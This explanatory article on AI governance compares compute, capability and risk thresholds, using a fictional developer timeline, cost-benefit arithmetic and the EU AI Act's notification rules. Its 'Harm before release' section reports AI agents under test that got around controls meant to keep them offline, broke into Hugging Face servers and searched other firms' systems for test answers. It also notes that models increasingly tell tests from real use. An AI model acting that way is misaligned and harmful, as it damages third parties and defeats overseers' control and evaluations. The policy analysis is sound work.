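# Thresholds that can be observed before an AI capability is developed, and why governance values them

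## What can be observed before a capability exists?

In AI governance, a threshold is a value, set in advance, above which a developer must take extra safety measures. Some thresholds are based on facts that exist before the AI system does, mainly the amount of computation its developer plans to use for training. Others are based on what the system can do, which nobody can test until the system is at least partly trained. The European Union, and for a time the United States, wrote the first kind into their rules for the most capable systems, although the harms they were concerned about come from what such systems can do.

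### How developers make a model

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers (parameters, or weights) arranged in a structure called an architecture. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, the model processes examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The developer chooses the data, the size and the method, but does not set the weights by hand or choose the resulting abilities one by one, and often has to find out afterwards what those abilities are.

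Pre-training, the first stage, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and takes the model through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. Post-training then refines the model, either with further examples from a chosen field or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is the use of the trained model, as when somebody types a question and the chips compute an answer. A single answer takes far less computation than training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that the total for all answers from a widely used system can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. Newer "reasoning" systems also use more computation per answer because they work through intermediate steps first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,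 improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation during inference.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit in which chip makers quote speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, about 5,300 chips would take ten weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Real chips run below their top speed, so a real run would need more of them to finish in that time. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety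 Report's figures.

An evaluation tests what a trained or partly trained model can do. It may be an exam, such as MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, or a practical exercise, such as finding the security flaws in a piece of software. Developers also track loss, a measure of the error in the model's predictions, throughout training. Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but capabilities, which are abilities to complete concrete tasks, improve much less regularly.

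### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds by what they measure and by the job each can do.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties apply. It is an initial filter for picking out the few models that deserve a closer look, and perhaps some precautions in the meantime, such as better protection against theft. Heim and Koessler compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform with 45 million monthly users must assess the systemic risks it creates. The user count helps the regulator decide which platforms to examine, though reaching 45 million does not in itself make a platform harmful.

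A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help substantially with a cyberattack, at which further safeguards are needed. Koessler and colleagues treat it as the main trigger for action, up to a pause in development.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI equivalent might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. In principle, risk thresholds are the best of the three types because they directly address the harm people care about. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on them alone, so the paper recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability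 thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

The earlier a quantity is available, the worse it is as a guide to harm. A developer can state its planned training compute before training begins, but Heim and Koessler connect that figure to risk only through a chain of imperfect correlations (compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk). Capability is more closely tied to harm, but testing it requires a model. Risk depends both on the model and on factors outside it, such as how many people would misuse it and how well society has prepared.

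### One developer's timeline

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, sets out to train a model much larger than any it has made before, and leases a data centre that a cloud provider will build for it. Month zero is the day construction begins.

Construction takes Tarn's provider 20 months, which is not unusual. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it covers needed between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of power. Outside researchers can learn a good deal at this stage because large AI data centres need cooling equipment that is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff count the cooling units and fans on satellite images, estimate the power supply from them, and infer the number of chips. They check the result against building permits and company statements. For one Google site in Omaha, the estimate from seven cooling towers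 almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. Estimates of chip sales are also available. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that these come from financial reports and analysts because exact figures are often unavailable.

Satellite imagery gives an incomplete picture, though. Epoch AI put its coverage at 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a range of 30% to 78%. Who rents a given site is often secret, and the same building may be used for experiments, training or deployment. Even the size of a building project is partly a forecast. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 site in Memphis to hold the equivalent of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, but a later Epoch AI estimate puts it at about 1.1 million. For Tarn, an outsider can work out only an upper limit on computation. If the site holds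 the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, three months at full speed would yield roughly 1.5 × 10^27 operations, and the actual run could use any fraction of that.

In month 14, Tarn's engineers plan the run. They settle the architecture and the amount of data, then use these to calculate the training compute. A large run costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so they have good reason to get the figure right. At this point, the figure is in an internal Tarn document. The cloud provider knows what hardware Tarn has ordered. It may also have a statement of what the hardware is for, but *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that this is difficult to verify. A regulator learns the figure if Tarn reports it, voluntarily or because a law requires it, while outside researchers still have only their ceiling.

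Pre-training runs from month 20 to month 24. Tarn watches the loss fall and can save and test unfinished versions of the model. The provider has billing records and basic data on how heavily the chips are being used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judge that this is probably enough for providers to develop ways of telling a large training run from inference and of counting the operations used. The know-your-customer proposal was more doubtful, since training and inference both demand intensive computing. The two positions are closer than they look, because Heim and colleagues are describing techniques that providers could build, and they concede that workload classification still has to be made robust against evasion. They add that without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell what kind of data went into the training or whether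 the customer ran a particular evaluation. Some leading developers also own their data centres, so there is no separate provider to observe their training runs. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate, and several of them train large models themselves.

Post-training then runs from month 24 to month 27, with Tarn alternating between further training and tests. Outsiders can see almost nothing of this, and compute is a poor guide to how much the model is improving. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically used about 1% of the compute of pre-training. These figures are from 2024, before developers put as much into reinforcement learning as they do now. If a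 test in month 26 shows that Tarn's model can break into an ordinary company network without human help, Tarn's own testers are the first people in a position to observe that capability.

From month 27, Tarn's staff use the model in their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders, including policymakers, know particularly little about AI systems in internal use. A regulator may learn of the new ability at this stage if Tarn chooses to disclose it, but Pistillo (2024) complains in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that information about capabilities often comes out only at deployment.

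Outside researchers cannot test the model themselves until it is released in month 30. A government body may have tested it earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, evaluates models before deployment, by agreement with developers rather than by legal right. Performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in the world, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing may miss a dangerous ability.

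What the model can do also changes after release. Some months later, another firm connects Tarn's model to software that lets it plan and use tools, or simply allows it more computation per answer, and it succeeds at tasks it failed in month 30. If Tarn had published the weights, anyone with the hardware could retrain them. The provider may notice a heavier inference load without learning what the model can now do. Extra computation at inference doesn't change the training-compute figure from month 14, and *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews the existing compute-threshold regimes, finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

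### What counts as knowing in advance

Before month 26, several people could have claimed to know something about Tarn's network-intruding model, but they would have meant quite different things.

A satellite analyst or a regulator with Tarn's compute figure has observed an input to the model's development. The figure may be exact and is in principle auditable, but it describes only the effort that goes into the model.

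Someone else might extend the trend in earlier models' hacking scores to a model of Tarn's planned size and predict that it will probably be able to hack a whole network. This forecast concerns the capability itself, but it isn't based on any observation of Tarn's model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking indicators of where capabilities are heading but advises against treating them as automatic trip wires, partly because capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their significance when they are reached.

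Tarn's testers might have found in month 23 that the half-trained model could already carry out single steps of an intrusion. This is early detection, which means finding a step towards the capability in a weaker or unfinished model. Pistillo, of the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes breaking dangerous capabilities down into "precursory capabilities" of this kind, each of which would serve as a warning well before a model reaches the red line. He wants developers to share information about these capabilities as soon as internal tests reveal them.

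Lead time is the time between a warning signal and the arrival of the capability it warns of. For Tarn, ground-breaking gives 26 months of lead time, the planned compute gives 12, and the month-23 test gives 3. The earliest signal is also the vaguest, since a building site is compatible with almost any model, or with none. Lead time also depends on who receives the signal. A regulator who learns the compute figure only when pre-training starts has 6 months instead of 12, and a researcher who first tests the model at release is 4 months late. These intervals can be measured only once the capability has arrived, so any lead time given before then is a forecast.

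The phrase "threshold that can be observed in advance" is slightly misleading, because observers see an input or a precursor and infer the capability from it. Proponents of compute thresholds mostly accept this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) grants that tying scrutiny to capabilities and risks would be more direct, but defends compute as a proxy because governments often learn of a capability only after training or even deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats inputs as only a proxy for what systems can do.

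An early observation can be false, or it can be true and still be a poor basis for predicting what a model will do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites as advantages of training compute that developers can estimate it before they build the model and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it, but finds that it has limited power to predict risk. Better auditing would help with false figures, but a regulator with an accurate early figure would still have to guess whether the model will be able to break into computer networks or will just be better at translation.

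## Why is it useful to know before a capability is developed?

Testing a model reveals much more than a compute figure from a year earlier, but the usual argument for wanting the earlier figure is that it gives more time to prepare. Some safeguards take longer to build than a model takes to train. Some harms are permanent, and a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. If these claims are right, a duty that begins only when a finished model fails a test will sometimes begin too late.

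### Safeguards can take longer than training

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They expect protection against the best-resourced thieves to take years of concerted effort. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the two-year figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

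Early warning can be useful because safeguards may take time to prepare. Some depend on unfinished research. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users could still persuade 2024 models to comply. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) saw no guarantee that researchers would solve this by any particular date. Other safeguards need staff. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also by Karnofsky, cites a statement by the developer Anthropic that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have much chance of finishing the next level of protection before a model needed it.

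Tarn, the fictional company in the timeline above, releases its model in month 30. Suppose it needs a safeguard that takes two years to build. If Tarn starts in month 26, when its testers find that the model can break into company networks, the safeguard will be ready in month 50, almost two years after release. If it starts in month 14, when the engineers settle the planned compute, the safeguard will still be eight months late. Of these three events, only the ground-breaking in month zero comes early enough, and nobody can say much about the model then. If the safeguard takes nine months instead, Tarn can wait for the compute figure and finish in month 23, but waiting for the test result would delay it until month 35.

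Discovering a dangerous capability late matters most when the damage cannot be undone. A company that has published a model's weights, or had them stolen, cannot get every copy back. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, so even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not help. Clymer and colleagues add that a stolen system can continue to improve after the theft.

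According to Heim and Koessler, a quantity that developers can estimate before training is useful in practice because a developer who knows that a run will be very large can put strong cybersecurity in place for the run itself. Tarn's half-trained weights would already be worth stealing in month 23, when its testers would have seen only single steps of an intrusion. Heim and Koessler add the condition that the developer should be free to relax the security if later tests show that the model is harmless.

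### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them carry out tasks by themselves. Some of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models, with weaker safeguards than it applies to released ones. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and some searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the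 intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of this. A law whose duties begin at release would never have applied to it. A duty that depends on the result of a capability test would have helped little more, because the harm happened during the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If the company's own after-the-fact assessment is correct, OpenAI already had a useful safeguard but was not applying it at the stage where it was needed. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

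The incident is much weaker evidence for compute thresholds in particular. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part in the break-in. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable to it in scale, so a compute figure would hardly have distinguished the two.

OpenAI also had about six weeks of warning before the break-in, but this helped very little because nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier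 response.

### Other uses of early notice

Early notice also gives developers legal certainty, which is useful even where nobody expects a disaster. A developer can work out from its own plans whether a compute threshold will cover its next model, and can budget for the legal duties before it pays for training. If the law depended on capability alone, the developer might not learn its legal position until after the training run. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million.

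Knowing in advance also helps evaluators, because the most informative tests of whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon are slow and expensive. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes trials in which people without expertise attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, using a harmless substitute for the pathogen. Evaluators need time to recruit participants and run these trials. If they first hear of a model two weeks before its release, they can do little more than test it with exam questions.

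Rules may also be easier to agree on before anybody knows whom they will hurt. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. Once a model exists, its developer knows what a delay will cost, and officials know which company they would be holding back. Before that, every developer has some reason to want a rule that would restrain the others. This advantage is limited because few companies can pay for the largest training runs, and everybody knows which ones they are.

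Rivals might also be able to check each other's compute figures. Heim and Koessler think outside parties could do this without seeing a model's design or training data, which could let companies, and perhaps even states, hold one another to commitments. Test results are harder to share because they can reveal how far a company's methods have advanced. Methods for checking compute are still undeveloped, but the aim is coherent, whereas it is hard to imagine rival states letting each other test their best models.

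### The Collingridge dilemma

All this assumes that regulators should act while they still know little. David Collingridge described the problem with that, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily control a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

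The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policymakers. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

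A compute threshold can separate early decisions that impose little burden from later ones that impose more, though it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Heim and Koessler propose that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. A developer that crosses a compute threshold might have to notify the regulator and test the model, while burdensome restrictions would come only after the results.

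Other fields use the same two-step arrangement. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an assessment of ecological risk by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and studies the risk thoroughly only if they do. The EU uses its count of platform users in a similar way. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that processes personal data "on a large scale" must assess the risks to the people concerned, and member states have set their own figures for what counts as large, mostly based on the number of people whose data is processed.

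These analogies are only partial. They show that regulators often use an easy measurement to decide where to look more closely, but in most of them the thing measured already exists, such as a contaminant in the soil or a platform's 45 million users. The data protection rule is a closer match because it requires the assessment before the processing starts, but the organisation already knows what it intends to do with the data. An AI developer planning a training run doesn't know which abilities it will produce.

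### When is a warning worth paying for?

A simple rule helps to separate the cases where early action makes sense from those where it doesn't. Let p be the chance that the dangerous capability arrives, H the harm it would then do, and C the cost of taking precautions now. Let r be the share of the harm that the lead time allows people to avert. Precaution pays when

p × r × H > C.

Suppose p is 0.05, H is 1,000 and C is 20, with H and C in any common unit. The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so precaution is worthwhile only if r is above 20/50, or 0.4. The table keeps H and C fixed and varies p.

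| Chance of the capability (p) | Expected harm (p × H) | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 2 (impossible) |
| 0.02 | 20 | 1 (impossible) |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 0.04 |

At a chance of 2% or below, precaution at this cost is never worthwhile, however much lead time it provides. At 50%, it is worthwhile even if the lead time prevents only a twentieth of the harm.

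It is easy to overestimate r, which should cover only the harm that people could not have averted by reacting once they saw the capability. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. Early cases would prompt banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and they might control the problem before losses became very large, so a year's warning adds little. If r is 0.1 and p is 0.05, the precaution prevents an expected 5 units of harm at a cost of 20. With stolen weights, r may be much higher, because people can do little after the theft.

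The value of r also does not rise steadily with the length of the warning. A 12-month warning may be worth almost nothing if the only effective safeguard takes 24 months. If people ignore the warning, as OpenAI's staff in effect did in June, r is zero however early the warning came.

A warning can also be accurate and early but still useless, because it doesn't change the decision. Suppose r is 0.5, so precaution is worthwhile when p is above 0.04. A regulator learns that a planned run exceeds the compute threshold and raises her estimate of p from 0.01 to 0.03. Her estimate is still below 0.04, so she should do the same as before. The warning is worth getting only if it could raise her estimate above 0.04.

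The downsides of a safeguard need the same care. Karnofsky includes the delay or loss of beneficial uses among them, which sets a high bar. If a measure is quick and has few downsides, he sees no need for an elaborate system of advance commitments, because developers can take it as soon as the risk looks plausible.

### The case for waiting

Many people who accept this arithmetic still reject early triggers. Take 100 planned models, each with a 5% chance of the capability, and let r be 0.5. On average, precautions for all of them cost 2,000 and avert 2,500, so the rule recommends them. But an average of 95 models would be harmless, and their developers would pay 1,900 of the 2,000 for precautions that avert no harm. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that a compute threshold could keep evaluators so busy with large, benign models that a smaller, dangerous one goes unexamined. In that case,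 the early trigger would waste evaluators' time as well as developers' money.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has observed p or H for a capability that doesn't exist. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators impose these duties because the models might be very risky, without being sure that they are. An advocate can then get the answer she wants by assuming a larger catastrophe. If H is a million, p is one in ten thousand and r is 0.4, their product is 40, which is twice the cost of 20. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, likewise objects that a sufficiently terrible possibility can justify almost any precautionary spending.

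The RAND authors also think people tend to underestimate the drawbacks of acting early. Compliance favours large companies over start-ups. Barriers to open-source development concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrictions may hold back defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the research projects that scientists never start because of restrictions. If an AI system helps someone carry out an attack, by contrast, the harm will be visible and people will look for someone to blame. Political pressure may therefore favour precautions whose drawbacks appear late and are spread across many people.

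Rules can also become fixed too early. Once a legislature chooses a quantity to regulate by, forms, agencies and legal departments are built around it, and the people who work with them will have an interest in keeping it. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on its "actual risks regardless of these factors". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him and disagrees with the answer he implied. But the question is fair, and a regulator who attaches heavy duties to an input before anyone has seen the capability can't answer it very well.

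The RAND report therefore argues that demonstrated capabilities should guide security policy. On this view, a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the moment it exists, and governments should judge whether it shifts the balance between attackers and defenders. The report expresses caution about automatic trip wires, partly because AI systems have already passed milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy.

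This is only a limited argument for waiting. The report contrasts demonstrated capability with widespread deployment, and its authors want governments to have access to models before release. They also advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building testing facilities a few years too early. So they too would spend money before anyone has demonstrated the capability. They disagree with supporters of early triggers about how much a developer should have to do based on a forecast.

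Some critics want a stricter threshold that requires evidence of actual harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard leads regulators to neglect certain risks systematically. They note that calls for evidence-based policy helped to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. These cases show how an industry can misuse a reasonable demand for evidence, but not that the demand is unreasonable for AI. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas no such evidence can exist for a capability that nobody has built. More usefully, they propose that regulation's first aim should be to produce evidence. An early duty to notify and test would do that, and it would be useful even if most tests found nothing.

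### Agreeing now on what to do later

People who disagree about how soon a capability will arrive may still agree on what should happen if it does. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to delay deployment or further development if a model reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are in place. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of a model that could guide someone with no expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, a developer could deploy such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. By late 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this general kind.

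The commitment lowers the expected cost because the developer pays for most of the work only if the danger looks real. Suppose that the developer spends 2 of the original 20 units on planning and testing, and spends the other 18 on safeguards only after a worrying test result. If p is still 0.05 and tests raise the alarm for one model in ten, half of the alarms are false. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.8, and r has to exceed only about 0.08 instead of 0.4.

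Karnofsky hopes this will appeal both to people who think the capability is near and to people who think it may never come, since the second group would expect to do little beyond testing. But a sceptic who puts p at 0.001 should still vote no, because the expected harm is 1 unit and planning and tests use 2. However, she now expects to lose about 1 unit instead of 19, and she may well be willing to concede that much to a worried colleague.

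Safeguards that start later avert less, so r may fall along with the cost. The primer therefore proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is close, before it is clearly present. Most of these tests, such as exam questions in biology, are much easier than the real task. A model that fails them would probably give poor advice on weapons. Once models start passing, though, the easy tests no longer provide reassurance, and they don't show how close the danger is. Karnofsky therefore wants developers to prepare the hardest tests that are practical to run in advance, and to assume that the capability may well be present if a model passes those too.

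An early indicator such as planned compute is still useful under this arrangement. A developer can use it to decide when to schedule the hard tests and secure the weights, well before there is a result to act on. Transformer's commentary suggests limiting the burden by setting the threshold just above the models that people already understand, testing what crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous.

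An if-then commitment still binds a developer when the warning comes too late to prepare the safeguards, and the developer can then keep it only by stopping. For Tarn, a nine-month safeguard begun in month 14 would be ready before training ended, but if it were begun in month 26, the developer would have to hold back the finished model for five months past its planned release.

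## How can a law require notice before a model is trained?

A law can require notice of a training run only if the developer can work out the size of the run beforehand. For the largest runs, this isn't very difficult, because the developer has to decide in advance how many chips to use and for how long, and how large to make the model and its training data. Either pair of decisions is enough to estimate the run's size. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, give a formula for each estimate.

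### Estimating a run from its plan

The hardware method counts the operations that the chips will perform. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N), the length of the run in seconds (L), the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second (H) and the utilisation (U), which is the share of that top speed the chips reach on average:

C = N × L × H × U.

Suppose a developer plans to use 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and the engineers expect 35% utilisation. Ninety days are about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so

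C = 10^5 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The architecture method ignores the chips and starts from the model. Models read text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, a typical language model performs about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. With P parameters and D training tokens, this gives

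C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two examples describe different runs, since the 400-billion-parameter model would need only about 12 days on the 100,000 chips above. For the same run, the two methods should roughly agree, so a developer can use either to check the other. Both also work with little information. The Commission calculates one small language model's compute from only its 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It calculates an image model's compute from a published total of 200,000 chip-hours.

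### What the developer has to count

As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, in both pre-training and post-training. They also have to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material made by an AI model, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100.

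Developers may leave out tests of the model, failed data-generation experiments, exploratory research that only teaches their engineers something, and the training of auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one, the existing model's training doesn't count either, even though it may account for much of the new model's ability.

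Post-training is probably the hardest part to predict, because developers often look at the results before deciding how long to continue. Suppose a company plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, only for pre-training. If it later adds 40% for reinforcement learning, the total rises to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Utilisation, the share of their top speed that chips actually reach, is another common source of error. At 45% instead of 35%, the total in the first example would be 3.5 × 10^26, and at 25% it would be 1.9 × 10^26. The top speed also depends on how precise the numbers are. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission wants every operation to count equally, whatever its precision. The ceiling of 1.5 × 10^27 given earlier for the fictional company Tarn's data centre assumes 8-bit numbers and no idle time.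 With 16-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, the same chips would perform less than a fifth as many operations.

The short formula for the architecture method is meant for dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many recent large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model activated a tenth of its parameters at a time, the correct figure would be 3.6 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, and a developer who counted all the parameters would notify the Commission unnecessarily.

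The Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the developer believes the result to be accurate to within 30%. A developer can therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a run that ends slightly above 10^25. The developer must record its assumptions and give the figure to two significant digits when it notifies the Commission, although the second digit means little with a 30% margin.

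### The EU's two-week rule

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained, so Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That threshold may already be too low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

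*Article 52* requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

That wording doesn't mention the start of training. Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, comes closer. It explains that large runs take considerable planning and companies allocate the computing resources up front, so they can know before training is complete whether the model will pass the threshold. For the same reason, the European Commission's guidelines set an earlier date. They ask companies to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to give notice within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold.

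The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission's reading is hard to dispute for the largest runs, because a company that has leased 100,000 chips for 90 days can't plausibly claim not to know that it will pass 10^25 operations.

How much warning the rule gives is less certain. Tarn's engineers settle the planned compute in month 14 and training starts in month 20, so a prompt notice would reach the Commission more than five months before training starts. But if Tarn put off its formal estimate until the day before the run and then took the full two weeks to notify, the 100,000-chip cluster in the example would pass 10^25 FLOP after 3.3 days and reach about 4 × 10^25 by the time the notice arrived. A regulator could argue that Tarn had known much earlier and had failed to notify "without delay", but would need evidence of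 what Tarn knew and when.

The notice can be short. It must contain the estimate and a description of how the company arrived at it. Tarn doesn't have to describe the abilities it expects the model to have unless it wants to contest the classification.

The heavier duties are to assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they apply once the model meets the threshold, which happens only a few days into a run of this size. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, so the rules also cover unfinished weights.

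A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected compute during and after training, and give notice if either reaches the threshold. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is 9 × 10^25, so another company could use several times as much compute as the notification threshold to improve it without having to give notice.

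A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds out about the model another way, it can still designate the model as a systemic risk.

### Contesting the presumption with a forecast

A developer may argue in its notice that its model, although above the threshold, won't be among the most advanced. The developer has no test results before training, so the European Commission accepts forecast benchmark results, for example extrapolations from smaller models. It also strongly advises developers to add details such as the architecture, the amount of data and the tools the model is expected to use.

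Suppose a company plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at a time when the leading developers use twenty times as much. It could forecast that its model will score far below theirs, and the Commission would consider both the forecast and how little the run exceeds the threshold. It gets easier to argue that a model isn't among the most advanced as the leaders pull ahead, because "most advanced" isn't a fixed level. But the company can't escape its duties by arguing that its safeguards will make a highly capable model safe, because safeguards only help it meet those duties.

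A developer that forecasts its own model's abilities has an interest in a low forecast. The Commission therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue until the Commission accepts its argument. The Commission can also reverse its decision if the facts behind it change substantially or turn out to be wrong, and the developer has to report such a change. A model that scored far above its forecast would presumably be grounds for reversal. This is a useful check, but it comes after the Commission has released the developer from its duties for part of the development, possibly including the months when the dangerous ability appeared.

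### Forecasting the next level of risk

Most of the detail on how to carry out the duties is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance. A signatory writes a framework for managing its models' risks, and divides a risk such as cyberattack into tiers according to what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must then estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

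The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company has to justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys or other companies' forecasts.

Suppose Tarn's best model can carry out single steps of an intrusion, and the next tier is breaking into an ordinary company network without help. Tarn might estimate a 20% chance of reaching that tier by month 24 and a 60% chance by month 30. The framework is due at most four weeks after the notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before release, so if Tarn gives notice promptly in month 14, this forecast would be due by about month 15, five months before training starts.

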